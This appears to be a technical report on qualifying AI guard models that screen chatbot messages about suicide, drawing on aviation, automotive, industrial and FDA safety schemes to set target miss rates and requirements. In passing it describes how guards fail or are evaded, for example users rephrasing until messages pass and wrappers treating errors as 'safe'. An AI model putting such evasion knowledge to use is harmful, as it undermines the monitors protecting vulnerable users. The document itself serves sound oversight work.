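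The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a less formal approach to software that medical-device makers use in production and quality management. Its current, non-binding guidance, *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), replaced a September 2025 version and expressly covers AI and machine-learning tools. Manufacturers work out which failures are reasonably foreseeable, even if unlikely, and whether any of them could cause a quality problem that compromises safety. If so, the software poses a "high process risk", and the amount of testing should match the harm the device could do to a patient.

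The FDA gives two examples of software that orders materials and delivers them to the production line, differing only in who checks the materials before use. The risk is high if the software does the checking, but not if a qualified person does, because that person should catch a wrong delivery. The FDA's list of typically high-risk software includes any that decides, with little or no human review, whether a product is acceptable.

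### Classifying a guard that grades tests

Suppose the company behind the companion chatbot wants to replace its main model. It sends the new model a set of prompts about suicide and self-harm, the guard marks each answer safe or unsafe, and the company releases the model if few enough are marked unsafe.

None of these schemes legally covers an ordinary chatbot, so the classification is by analogy. Even for a chatbot that is a medical device, the FDA guidance does not cover verifying the device's own software. The aviation scheme also requires a software level. An unsafe reply could contribute to a user's death, which suggests level B. That level covers failures that could kill or seriously injure a few people. Level A would give the same result, since the two levels differ only under criterion 1.

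Under the aviation rules, the guard needs no qualification for a test in which a trained reviewer reads every answer, including those the guard passed, and independently decides whether it is safe. The guard only labels answers, so it cannot insert an error, though it can miss one. It also automates a check, but the reviewer repeats that check on every answer and so verifies the guard's output.

Under ISO 26262, the guard is TI2 because a miss could hide a defect. If the deployer can show that the reviewers would reliably catch the guard's misses, error detection is TD1 and the result is TCL1, so the guard again needs no qualification. Under IEC 61508, the guard is a T2 tool, and the deployer can name the human review as the measure against misses.

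Under the FDA's approach, the guard would probably not be high-risk, because the reviewers should stop an unsafe model before its release. It would not be lowest-risk either, because the FDA considers software that judges a product before a person does riskier than software that merely collects data for review. The deployer would still do some testing, perhaps by informally trying to make the guard fail.

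Without the reviewers, the answer to all three of the FAA's questions becomes yes. If the deployer uses the result only as evidence about the answers the guard graded, criterion 3 applies and the guard needs TQL-5. If the deployer also uses it to cancel other safety checks, criterion 2 applies and the guard needs TQL-4.

Under ISO 26262, the guard is still TI2, but nothing is likely to catch its misses before release, so error detection falls to TD3 and the guard is rated TCL3. Careful human review of a sample of passed answers might justify TD2, which would lower the rating to TCL2. Under IEC 61508, the guard remains a T2 tool, but the deployer now relies on it far more and has to find another measure against misses. For the FDA, it would pose a high process risk, and the deployer would probably need scripted tests, with written cases and expected results.

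Many deployers would compromise by having people review only the flagged answers. This catches no more of the guard model's misses than having no reviewers, so it should not change the classification.

In *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, NVIDIA engineers Di Miscio and Saracino (2026) apply the car industry's scheme to a similar tool, a system of language models that reviews the written requirements for DriveOS, NVIDIA's operating system for vehicles. The tool reports defects but cannot edit the requirements. They rate it TI2, because a false negative would mask an error, and TD1, because human reviewers, workflow rules and later development steps should catch its mistakes. They expect a rating of TCL1, provided nobody uses the tool as the sole evidence that the requirements are adequate.

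The TD1 rating is the weak point. Di Miscio and Saracino justify the tool by the scale of the work, because comparing tens of millions of document pairs would take people tens of thousands of working days. Engineers who cannot read everything cannot catch everything the tool overlooks, so much of the claimed confidence in error detection has to come from later steps. Di Miscio and Saracino also list complacency as a risk. If reviewers begin to skim whatever the tool has passed, error detection drops to TD2 or TD3 and the tool needs qualification. A chatbot company could easily make the same claim about its own reviewers, so a regulator should ask for evidence that they catch the tool's misses in practice.

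### Where the schemes disagree

| Scheme | A person independently judges every answer | Nobody reviews the answers |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and DO-330 | No qualification | TQL-5, or TQL-4 if other checks go |
| ISO 26262 | TCL1, no qualification | TCL3 |
| IEC 61508 | T2 | T2, with heavier reliance |
| FDA guidance | Probably not high process risk | High process risk |

Human review matters most in aviation and car making, where it can remove the need for qualification. It doesn't affect a tool's class under IEC 61508, because the classes depend on what the tool can do to the program. The FDA treats risk as a spectrum, so review reduces the work without eliminating it.

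The schemes also treat the severity of possible harm differently. In aviation, a tool under criterion 3 is always TQL-5, whether a fault in the software it checks could bring down an aircraft or only inconvenience the crew. Under ISO 26262 and the FDA guidance, higher stakes can call for stronger evidence about the same tool. The second approach seems more sensible for guard models, because a guard that grades replies about suicide should need more evidence than one that grades replies for bad language, even if people review neither guard's grades.

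Aviation's rules deal better with a company that drops other checks because of a tool. Criterion 2 requires the company to state which checks it intends to drop. Under ISO 26262, dropping them would affect the assessment only indirectly, if somebody noticed that fewer later steps remained to catch the tool's errors and lowered the TD rating.

A vendor's certificate is much more useful in car making than in aviation. Car makers often rely on a certificate from one of the TÜV certification organisations as evidence that a vendor built its tool properly. According to LDRA, such certificates don't count in aviation under DO-330, because authorities assess tools separately for each project. The vendor can instead supply a kit of test cases and expected results, which the customer runs in its own environment. A kit would suit guard models better than a general certificate, since each deployer chooses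 its own policy wording and threshold. The deployer would have to check that the vendor's test cases resemble its own traffic.

Past use is a poor basis for qualifying a guard, even though ISO 26262 highly recommends it for many tools. This method only works if people notice the tool's errors, and a guard's misses usually go unnoticed.

DO-330 similarly allows a company, as Pothon describes it, to qualify a tool at TQL-5, record its performance, and later propose dropping other checks that have never found an error. This could go badly wrong for guards. If the deployer's second check is another guard that misses the same errors as the first, it will find none of them, and that record will seem to justify removing it.

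Pothon also says that when a qualified tool checks the output of an unqualified one, the company has to prevent a single error from affecting both, for example by using tools from separate teams or with different technical approaches. The company also has to consider components the tools share. Two guards with different brand names may share a base model or training data, so a deployer should find out whether they do before counting one as a check on the other.

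### Do the rules fit a machine-learning classifier?

All four schemes were developed for conventional software, where a programmer writes down what the program should do and the program does the same thing each time. Guard models meet neither assumption, and the lack of a specification is the more serious problem.

Engineers often repeat that only deterministic tools can qualify. Under DO-178B, a deterministic tool produces the same output for the same input in the same environment. Kornecki points out that this definition doesn't depend on how the tool arrives at its output, so a guard with fixed weights could meet it. For example, a deployer can make Shieldstral's verdicts close to repeatable by fixing the software, hardware and threshold. A guard that writes out its reasoning may generate words partly at random, so its verdict can change between runs, but the deployer can usually switch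 the randomness off.

A deployer cannot predict which messages a guard will catch just from knowing that it is repeatable. If a conventional code checker finds a forbidden instruction in one file, engineers can reasonably expect it to find the same instruction in other files, because a programmer wrote a rule for it. A guard has no such rule to inspect, and even a perfectly repeatable one may flag "I want to end my life" but miss the same wish in teenage slang every time.

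Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe the same difficulty with neural networks on board aircraft. The network's outputs reflect patterns in the training data rather than requirements that a person wrote. Engineers normally measure how much of a program their tests have exercised, but a single test can exercise all of a neural network, so a score of 100% is nearly meaningless.

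This undermines validation under ISO 26262, which the chip maker Analog Devices summarises as providing evidence that the tool's errors either do not occur or will be detected. Developers' own figures show that guard models do miss some cases, so the deployer can only argue that something else will detect the misses, which is what the TD rating already measures. Validation can make up for weak checks elsewhere when the tool is conventional, but a guard that has passed validation may still need other checks to catch its misses.

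TQL-5 looks more promising. Under normal conditions, the tool has to meet its operational requirements, which state in writing what it must do. A deployer could include a minimum recall in those requirements, so a guard could comply despite some misses. It is unclear whether an aviation authority would accept such a requirement for a checking tool. TQL-4 is a worse fit because nobody can fully describe what a trained classifier does.

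Pothon mentions a compromise that would work well for guard models. If a tool's documents fall short of TQL-4, the company may still qualify it at TQL-5, provided it claims credit only for what the tool checked directly. A deployer with little information from its vendor could therefore use the guard's grades as evidence, but not as a reason to drop its other safety checks.

People who work with these standards disagree about whether AI tools can qualify today. In *AI-Based Tooling*, Charrier (2026), speaking for the aerospace software company Wind River, argues that probabilistic results do not really fit the qualification process, so a human must stay in the loop until the standard changes. Qt keeps AI out of the core of its code checker, Axivion, so that the product can still be qualified. *Culture Clashes* (2026), a paper on language models in safety-critical engineering, warns that such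 tools "remain prone to errors".

Validas, a consultancy specialising in tool qualification, disagrees, saying that companies can apply ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 to AI tools that help develop and verify systems.

The two positions can be reconciled. Any tool can go through the classification, as NVIDIA's did, and a tool with enough human review may need nothing more. But a company that wants to remove the human reviewers needs strong evidence about the tool itself, which is difficult to produce because the existing methods suit conventional software.

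Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, suggests applying aviation's discipline to the documents that instruct an AI system. Engineers cannot trace requirements through a neural network's code, but a written policy is a fixed text that reviewers can check. They can see whether it defines success, sets limits, explains how people will verify the results, and states when it needs another review. This would help with guards that read a policy at run time, since a vague policy will probably produce poor verdicts. But Alloula and colleagues found that a complete policy does not guarantee that the guard follows it.

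### What the draft standards cover

Most published aviation work concerns machine learning inside an aircraft, or the tools that engineers use to build it. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025), for example, finds DO-178C too inflexible for certifying systems that learn from data. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) objective under which a company should qualify its training environment, meaning the hardware and software it trained the model on, if it wants credit for the claim that its training process reliably produces a safe model. EASA prefers companies to rely less on that claim and concentrate on the finished model. A deployer could do the same with a bought-in guard, because it will probably never see the guard's training environment.

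The main draft standard on machine learning in aviation is ED-324, also known as ARP6983. Its first issue covers models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service, and it excludes software above level C, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The drafters were then working through about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish in June 2026, but the target is now 31 December 2026, according to the working group's web page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*. The standard is for machine learning built into aircraft and air traffic systems, so it may not settle how to qualify a classifier that only checks other software.

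Other projects address tools more directly. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows that EASA's plan for 2024 to 2027 includes work on "trustworthy AI tools". ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), from a workshop on open-source software in safety-critical systems, reports that a draft international standard, ISO 22440, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The revision of DO-330 is further off, with a target of June 2029 given in EUROCAE's *Aviation Software Standards*.

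Regulators can act before these standards are ready. The FAA has agreed with Collins Aerospace on what evidence would support a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the company submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, details of the training data and process, and test results. Collins deliberately chose a low-risk function, at level D, in which a pilot makes the final decision.

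A regulator could reach a similar agreement about a guard that grades safety tests, but would find the results harder to judge. The altitude network replaced a conventional algorithm, which presumably gave the engineers correct answers to compare it with. Only people can supply the correct verdict on a chatbot's reply to a suicidal user, so an agreement would need to begin with tests in which people still read the answers that the guard passes.

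## Setting a target for a guard model that screens live traffic

A guard that grades safety tests runs before the company releases the chatbot, so later checks may still catch what it missed. A guard that screens live traffic has no later checks to catch its misses. It works more like the emergency shutdown system in a chemical plant, which monitors a process run by a separate control system and intervenes when the process becomes dangerous. The chatbot's main model corresponds to that control system.

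Engineers call the job of such a device a safety function. The industrial standard IEC 61508 defines this as a function intended to achieve or maintain a safe state in respect of a specific hazardous event. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) gives the emergency stop as an example. Under IEC 61508, companies should first make the design safe, then add guards and protective devices, and then inform users about the remaining risk, according to the technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024). Training a chatbot to answer suicidal users well belongs to the first step, a guard model to the second, and a helpline number at the bottom of the screen to the third.

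Unlike most industrial plants, which have an obvious safe state such as closed valves or no power, a conversation with a suicidal person has none. If the guard blocks the message, the person may be left with nobody to talk to. The deployer therefore has to decide what should happen after a flag before it can say whether the guard has worked.

### What a protection layer must show

Chemical plants rarely depend on one device to keep a runaway reaction from causing an explosion. They may have a control system, an alarm that an operator answers, an automatic shutdown and a relief valve, each of which is a protection layer. *Is It Really An Independent Protection Layer?* (2010) explains that in layer of protection analysis, engineers take one accident scenario at a time and work out whether the plant has enough independent layers to meet the company's criteria for tolerable risk. They credit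 each layer according to how often it would fail when needed. A layer that fails one time in ten cuts the risk by a factor of 10, and two independent layers of that kind cut it by a factor of 100.

Because the credits multiply, a layer must meet strict conditions to receive one. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) lists seven attributes in its glossary entry *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*. The Petro Solutions, a website on process safety, gives a shorter list that includes independence, specificity, dependability and auditability.

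A layer is independent if neither the failure of another layer nor the event that started the trouble stops it from working. A guard model may not be independent, because teenage slang that confuses the main model could confuse the guard too. The guard would then be least reliable in the conversations where it is most needed.

A protection layer is specific if its designers built it to stop the accident under analysis. For example, a guard whose self-harm category covers only replies that encourage self-harm is not specific to a user who announces a plan to die. This sense of specificity is different from the share of safe content that a guard lets through.

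A dependable layer works when needed, with a failure probability that the company can state. Recall is only part of this. The Petro Solutions' *Rules for Independent Protection Layer (IPL)* requires functional tests to cover every component, including the sensors, the logic and the final element that acts. In a chatbot, the final element is whatever happens after the guard flags a message. If a guard catches 95% of suicidal messages but sends them to an inbox that nobody reads, it protects no one. The whole layer's failure probability is therefore at least as high as the guard's miss rate.

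Auditability means people can check the layer regularly. The audit should confirm that the layer would prevent the accident if it worked as designed, and should record the layer's condition and any changes since the last audit. An audit of a guard has to include reading some of the messages it passed.

### Two readings of a 5% miss rate

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4. It has two scales. For a function that the plant needs no more than once a year, the scale gives the average probability that the function fails when called on. For a function in more frequent use, it gives the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. PR electronics, an instrument maker, lists the bands:

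| Level | Rare use: failures per demand | Frequent use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs describes SIL 1 as allowing at most one dangerous failure in 10 demands, or one in 100,000 hours.

Suppose that each suicidal message to the companion chatbot counts as one demand on the guard. The guard misses 5% of them, so its failure probability is 0.05 and it reduces the risk by a factor of 1/0.05, or 20. That is inside the SIL 1 band, and a vendor could advertise it. (Llama Guard 4's 69% average recall on English text would give a factor of about 3, which is below the lowest band.)

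But the per-demand scale is for functions that the plant needs at most once a year, and this guard gets 1,000 demands a day. On the hourly scale, 50 misses a day is about two an hour, roughly 200,000 times the most that SIL 1 allows. To reach SIL 1, the guard could miss only one suicidal message in about 11 years, or one in every four million, and no guard model comes close to that rate.

The results differ because the per-demand figure leaves out how often demands arrive. With one demand a year, a 5% failure rate means one failure every 20 years, which a company might accept. With 365,000 demands a year, it means 18,250 failures a year. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), which applies integrity levels to machine learning, describes the per-demand scale as meant for less frequently used systems. A deployer with a busy service cannot choose that scale just because it gives a more favorable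 result.

### Where the comparison fails

The hourly scale would rule out every guard model and probably every human moderator, so it may not suit a chatbot.

Most misses probably don't lead to an injury. Some users are not in immediate danger, the main model may reply well without the guard's help, and several of the 1,000 messages may come from one person whose second message the guard catches. But even if only one miss in 1,000 led to an injury, the rate would be about 0.002 injuries an hour, still 200 times the SIL 1 limit.

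A better objection is that the guard serves every user of the chatbot, while an emergency stop usually protects only the few people near one machine. If the number of users doubled, the misses per hour would double, although no individual would be in greater danger. A regulator may reasonably care about the total, but a limit meant for one machine is a poor standard for judging it.

The bands also suit random failures better than a guard's misses. Hardware wears out more or less at random. Under the definition that ISO/IEC takes from IEC 61508, a systematic failure has a definite cause, and only a change to the design, procedures or something similar can remove it. Software faults are systematic, and so are most of a guard's misses. A guard may miss the same slang every time, so a 5% miss rate doesn't mean that every user has a 5% chance of being missed.

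The part of IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), on choosing integrity levels states that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified. A company may instead claim to have met the target if it has followed all of the standard's requirements. This works less well for machine learning. According to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), rigorous development methods are not enough, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) interprets IEC 61508 as recommending against AI at SIL 2 or above. A deployer therefore cannot qualify for an integrity level by measuring its guard's miss rate and looking it up in the table.

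Users can learn to get past a guard model, whereas the pressure in a boiler does not adapt to the relief valve. People who want banned images can rephrase their request until one version gets through, and a suicidal user who dislikes the crisis messages can learn which words trigger them. A miss rate measured on ordinary traffic may therefore greatly understate how often the guard fails with people who are trying to avoid it.

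### Deriving a target miss rate

The method behind the bands is still useful. The engineer starts with the harm people will tolerate and works back to an acceptable failure rate for the device. For a rarely used function, the required failure probability is the tolerable rate of hazardous events divided by the rate of demands, as Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which reproduces TR 5469 unchanged, takes a similar approach to AI. When developers cannot prove that a core function is safe, they derive its acceptable failure rate from the goals for the whole system and justify the result.

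For a guard model, the calculation can be written as:

target miss rate = *H* / (*D* × *f*)

*H* is the number of bad outcomes the deployer may allow per day, *D* is the number of harmful messages per day, and *f* is the share of those messages that the other safeguards would fail to handle.

Suppose a bad outcome for the companion chatbot is a suicidal message that gets neither a suitable reply nor a referral, and the deployer and its regulator agree to allow at most one a day. *D* is 1,000. If the main model would handle 90% of suicidal messages properly without the guard, *f* is 0.1 and the target miss rate is 1/(1,000 × 0.1), or 1%. The guard in the example, with its 5% miss rate, would fail because it would leave about five bad outcomes a day.

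This assumes that the main model and the guard fail independently. In the worst case, the main model mishandles every message that the guard misses, so it gets no credit, *f* is 1, and the target falls to 0.1%. The truth is probably somewhere between these two cases. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* makes the same point about industrial plants, where giving a partly dependent layer full credit may be too optimistic and giving it none is too pessimistic. A deployer that wants the easier target should have to show how often the main model correctly handles the messages that the guard misses.

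The process industry also limits the credit for ordinary control systems, whose main purpose is to run the plant. According to Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*, a plant can credit them with reducing risk by a factor of at most 10. A similar cap would make sense for a chatbot's safety training, since the main model's ordinary purpose is conversation. A deployer could then claim at most the 90% in the example.

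*H* is the hardest number to choose. IEC does not specify an integrity level for any particular safety function, and TR 5469 describes tolerable risk only as the level people accept in a given context, based on the current state of the art. California's SB 243 does not give a number either. A deployer that installs the guard in the example has already accepted up to 50 misses a day, whether or not anyone has written that down, though a written allowance of even one neglected suicidal message a day looks callous. A regulator that doesn't want to choose the number could require the deployer to state and defend one.

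Because misses cluster in some groups of users, the target should also apply separately to the groups that matter most, such as teenagers or speakers of each language the service supports. Otherwise the deployer could meet the overall target with a model that does very well with adults who write in English.

### False alarms and the threshold

Suppose the deployer tries to meet the target by lowering the guard's threshold, which raises its recall from 95% to 99% but reduces its specificity from 99% to 95%. These figures are invented, and only tests can show how lowering the threshold would affect a real guard.

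| Per day | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 50 | 10 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 49,950 |
| Hours of review, at two minutes a flag | 365 | 1,698 |

The lower threshold meets the 1% target. It catches 40 more suicidal messages a day and produces 39,960 more false alarms, or 999 for each extra message caught.

Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on what a flag triggers. If the chatbot only adds a helpline number to its reply, a false alarm does very little harm. If a person reviews every flag, the deployer needs more than 200 full-time reviewers. If a flag sends the police to someone's home, even the original 9,990 false alarms would be intolerable.

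If the guard's score is the true probability that a message is harmful, the deployer should flag the message when the score is higher than *F* / (*F* + *M*), where *F* is how bad a false alarm is and *M* is how bad a miss is. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be about 0.001. The threshold of 0.5 in Mistral's sample code for Shieldstral would be right only if the two errors were equally bad, which is hardly true of suicidal messages.

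A guard's score may not be a true probability. TR 5469 warns that classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence, and that developers need to calibrate confidence scores carefully before treating them as probabilities. A deployer would do better to test several thresholds on labelled messages from its own service than to rely on the formula.

False alarms can also make the service less safe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots and other physical AI systems, lists alert overload among the ways run-time monitors fail. Reviewers may start to skim if nine flags in ten are wrong, and a user who has had three crisis messages about a detective novel may ignore the fourth when it matters. TR 5469 describes a related problem with limits on AI systems that control equipment. If the limits are too tight, the system behaves like the limiter, and there is little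 point in using AI. Similarly, a companion chatbot that answers every sad remark with a helpline number would be of little use as a companion.

Deployers can ease the trade-off by matching the response to the score. For example, they might add a gentle question to the chatbot's reply when the score is low and bring in a person when it is high. They can also use two stages, as OpenAI does for self-harm. The slower second model removes false alarms, but it only checks messages that the fast classifier flagged, so it can't recover any that the classifier missed, and it may wrongly clear some that the classifier caught. If the classifier catches 99% of suicidal messages and the second model correctly keeps 98% of those, the pair has a recall of about 97%. The deployer should therefore apply its target to the pair.

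### How AI safety standards treat run-time monitors

TR 5469 sets no requirements and is about industrial safety systems, so it doesn't bind a chatbot operator. It sorts AI by how a company uses it and by how well existing safety methods cover the technology. An AI component that can make automated decisions within a safety-related system has usage level A1, and a guard that blocks or redirects messages on its own would fit that description. Level C includes AI that only provides extra risk reduction and isn't critical to keeping the risk acceptable. A deployer could not honestly claim level C for its guard if its target calculation relied on the guard.

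The report also defines three technology classes. Existing safety standards fully cover Class I. For Class II, developers can fill the gaps with additional methods, such as further testing. For Class III, no adequate methods were known when the report came out in January 2024. Deep learning models are likely to be in Class II or III, so a deployer would have to show that extra testing and monitoring can make up for what the existing standards lack.

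TR 5469 describes several ways to build a safe system around an AI component, including adding a monitor that detects potentially unsafe actions and switches to a safe backup. The monitor can use AI itself, but its developers then have to consider how independent it is of the system it monitors. A simple conventional monitor, such as a speed limiter on a robot, is often easier to justify. Conventional monitors are rarely an option for chatbots, because no short list of rules can recognise every suicidal message, so one learned system usually has to supervise another.

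Some engineers dislike relying on monitors in this way. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) reports interviews with practitioners in safety-critical machine learning, one of whom complained that safety had "moved from the model to the monitor". Interviewees also struggled to decide what a monitor should check, partly because they did not know how a model's confidence related to whether it was right. A deployer could respond to the first complaint by continuing to improve the main model, so that fewer dangerous conversations depend on the guard.

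Under TR 5469, developers of a monitor should consider which faults it detects, how those faults appear in operation, how well different monitors perform, and what intervention follows. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds a deadline for the response and a named authority to confirm or resolve the event. The deadline is important for a companion chatbot because a reviewer who opens a flag the next morning may be too late.

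TR 5469 also states that developers cannot obtain a hard upper bound on an AI system's error rate. They can estimate a maximum error with a stated level of statistical confidence, but only for inputs similar enough to the test data. A deployer can therefore provide evidence that a guard model meets its target miss rate, but cannot guarantee it.

The report's successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. According to BSI, the British standards body, it covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI tools for developing safety functions. It also considers how security threats can affect safety, which matters for guards that face attackers. Reynolds & Moore's *ISO/IEC TS 22440 Inside the Standard* (2026), the announcement of a June webinar, lists machine learning models for safety monitoring among the uses the specification will support,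 with the caveat that the draft may change. The comment period for the third part, which gives examples, closed in April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute.

People disagree about how much the specification should require of weaker safeguards. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a mailing-list post, Kindermann (2025), the head of functional safety at Pepperl+Fuchs, notes that some would regulate risk reduction below SIL 1 only lightly. Kindermann suggests that developers of such systems should still manage their requirements and configurations properly and have solid proof that the concept works. Guards like Llama Guard 4, which would fall below SIL 1 even on the generous per-demand scale, are a good reason to require at least that much.

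## Writing down what the guard model must catch

A target miss rate means little until someone has written down what counts as a miss. In aviation, that definition belongs in the tool operational requirements, a document that DO-330 calls for even at its least demanding level. Pothon explains that the tool's user typically writes it, and that it only needs to cover the functions the user relies on. A deployer that uses a 14-category guard just for detecting suicidal messages can leave out the other 13 categories, provided it doesn't later claim that the guard also protects users from fraud.

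The requirements document has to be complete, accurate, verifiable and consistent, as the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1044 Clarification of Objective 4 from DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0* (2020) confirms. It must also cover the work that the tool replaces, according to the forum's *FTP1003 Tool Operational Requirements Validation* (2018). Suppose people used to read the chatbot's messages and look back through the conversation whenever a remark was ambiguous. Requirements for a guard that sees only one message at a time would not cover looking back.

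A 2012 guide from Eclipse, an open-source project for programming tools, goes through the contents that DO-330 asks for. The main items translate to a guard model as follows:

| DO-330 item | What it becomes for a guard model |
|---|---|
| Context of use | The legal duty, the users, their languages, and what happens after a flag |
| Operating environment | The model version, policy text, threshold, software and hardware |
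| Inputs | The media (text, images or speech), the maximum length, and how much of the conversation the guard sees |
| Outputs | The verdict, score and category codes |
| Functions | The harm definition, with the required recall and specificity |
| Abnormal behaviour | What the service does after a timeout, an error or an unreadable verdict |
| User instructions | Known weaknesses, and the restrictions that follow from them |
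| Performance | The response time at peak load |

Even details that seem clerical, such as category codes, can cause misses. In the prompts that Artificial Analysis printed, one of NVIDIA's guards uses S6 for suicide and self-harm and S11 for threats. Llama Guard 4 uses S11 for self-harm and S6 for specialised advice. A deployer that switched from Llama Guard 4 to the NVIDIA guard without updating its own software could send threats to the crisis team and ignore suicidal messages.

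Length limits are just as easy to overlook. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) compared a new system with many existing guards, including WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI. The WildGuard tests cut off the end of any text longer than 2,048 tokens (word fragments). If a deployer used that setting and passed the guard a long conversation, the guard would lose the newest message, which is the one it most needs to read.

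The deployer also has to specify what happens when the guard fails to answer. Microsoft, which runs a content filter alongside OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud service, advises developers to check that the filter's result contains no error object. A program that looks only for the word "unsafe" could treat a failed check as a pass. In the *CourtGuard* comparison, the software around a guard called x-Guard recorded "safe" whenever the guard produced a long explanation with no category code. That may be tolerable in research, but in a live service it would let unsafe content through when the guard malfunctioned. DO-330 puts the detailed failure modes in a separate set of requirements that the developer writes. A deployer that buys a guard as a black box may never see those requirements, so it should specify for itself how failures must be handled.

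Published response times are little help with the last row of the table. Artificial Analysis timed each guard on one request at a time, but a service with a million messages a day receives about 12 a second on average and more at peak.

### Vendors' categories and the law

Defining the harm is the hard part because SB 243 concerns users who express suicidal thoughts, while vendors' categories, like Llama Guard 4's, mostly describe content that a chatbot should not produce or help with.

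Artificial Analysis's policy for gpt-oss-safeguard has the same gap. It covers requests for, or harmful depictions of, "suicide, self-harm, or eating-disorder encouragement or instructions", and treats everything outside its listed harms as safe. A guard that applied the policy as written could pass "I don't want to be here any more". The policy was reasonable for a general comparison of products, but an operator that copied it would leave this gap in its own guard.

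Vendors also differ in how they cover self-harm. NVIDIA's prompt lists "Suicide and Self Harm" as a category without defining it. Google's ShieldGemma, as Suleymanov and colleagues ran it, checks for dangerous content, hate, sexual content and harassment, but has no separate category for self-harm. In the same comparison, the category list for Llama Guard 4 prohibited content that describes self-harm, while the policy for gpt-oss-safeguard allowed description without endorsement. A chatbot's summary of a novel in which a character dies by suicide could therefore violate the Llama Guard 4 list but not the gpt-oss-safeguard policy. A vendor's recall figure for "self-harm" could be based on any of these definitions.

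The right definition also depends on the service. In *Azure OpenAI*, a post on a Microsoft help forum, Müller (2025) complained that the self-harm filter was blocking transcripts of psychiatry sessions that licensed clinicians had to document. This is only one customer's account, but it is easy to believe, because words that should trigger a referral on a companion chatbot are routine in a psychiatric clinic.

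A deployer can handle the mismatch by comparing the law's wording with the guard's categories, phrase by phrase, and marking what the categories don't cover. For example, clinicians distinguish a passive wish to be dead from a plan to kill oneself. "Suicidal thoughts" plausibly includes both, but a guard trained mainly on explicit statements may detect only the plans. The deployer then needs a custom policy or a second classifier for what the guard doesn't cover.

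### The policy text belongs to the configuration

If a guard reads its policy at run time, changing the policy's wording can change its verdicts, and *CourtGuard* offers some evidence of how much. In this system, language models argue for and against an answer using passages from a written policy, and then a judge model decides. On 300 answers from a jailbreak test set, the system was right 84.0% of the time with MLCommons's safety policy alone and 88.7% of the time with OpenAI's usage policies added. A careless edit could presumably lower accuracy.

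The policy's name doesn't fully identify the text the guard receives. Suleymanov and colleagues condensed MLCommons's 53-page standard to five pages, and for each answer the system retrieved the three passages that seemed most relevant. The verdict therefore also depends on how the standard was condensed and on the search settings. Microsoft similarly warns that the configuration of its interface and the design of the customer's application might affect filtering.

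Such details belong in DO-330's tool configuration index, which identifies exactly what the company qualified. For a guard, the index should include the full policy text, any instructions wrapped around it, the retrieval settings and the threshold. Under Eclipse's guide, a new version of a tool needs requalification of the affected parts. A new policy text should count as a new version.

The harm definition should be separate from the policy text. The definition states what the deployer needs to find, and it should change only when the law or the service does. The policy text is written to get one particular model to find it, and engineers may need to reword it many times. Annotators (the people who label the test messages) should work from the definition, because labels based on the policy text test only whether the guard follows its instructions. If the policy text omitted indirect statements,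 both the guard and the annotators would ignore them, and the guard would get an excellent score despite missing them.

Gpt-oss-safeguard reached 91.9% accuracy on answers that annotators had labelled under MLCommons's policy, the same policy that was in its prompt. On eight other datasets, most of which define harm differently, it reached 81.1%. Suleymanov and colleagues attribute the strong first result to the matching policy. The datasets also differ in difficulty, so the match probably explains only part of the gap.

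### Who decides what counts as harmful

Every recall figure compares the guard with reference labels, the human verdicts that the test treats as correct. It makes sense for clinicians to decide which messages are suicidal, and for a lawyer to confirm that the clinicians' definition covers everything in the statute. Cheaper annotators can do much of the labeling if clinicians settle the doubtful cases.

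Annotators will disagree, and simple percentages hide how much. If two annotators each mark 1,000 of the companion chatbot's million daily messages as suicidal, but only 500 of those are the same messages, they still agree on 99.9% of all messages. Researchers therefore often use a kappa statistic, which allows for chance:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement, and *P*ₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often the annotators use each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

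Suleymanov and colleagues had three people label chatbot answers to nine kinds of prompt, most of them attacks, and report an average kappa of 0.786. For one attack, all three agreed on 92% of the answers but kappa was only 0.527, probably because nearly all the answers were in the same class. For an attack that hides its request in clues, all three agreed on 64% of the answers and kappa was 0.475. A guard model's score on such answers depends partly on who labelled them.

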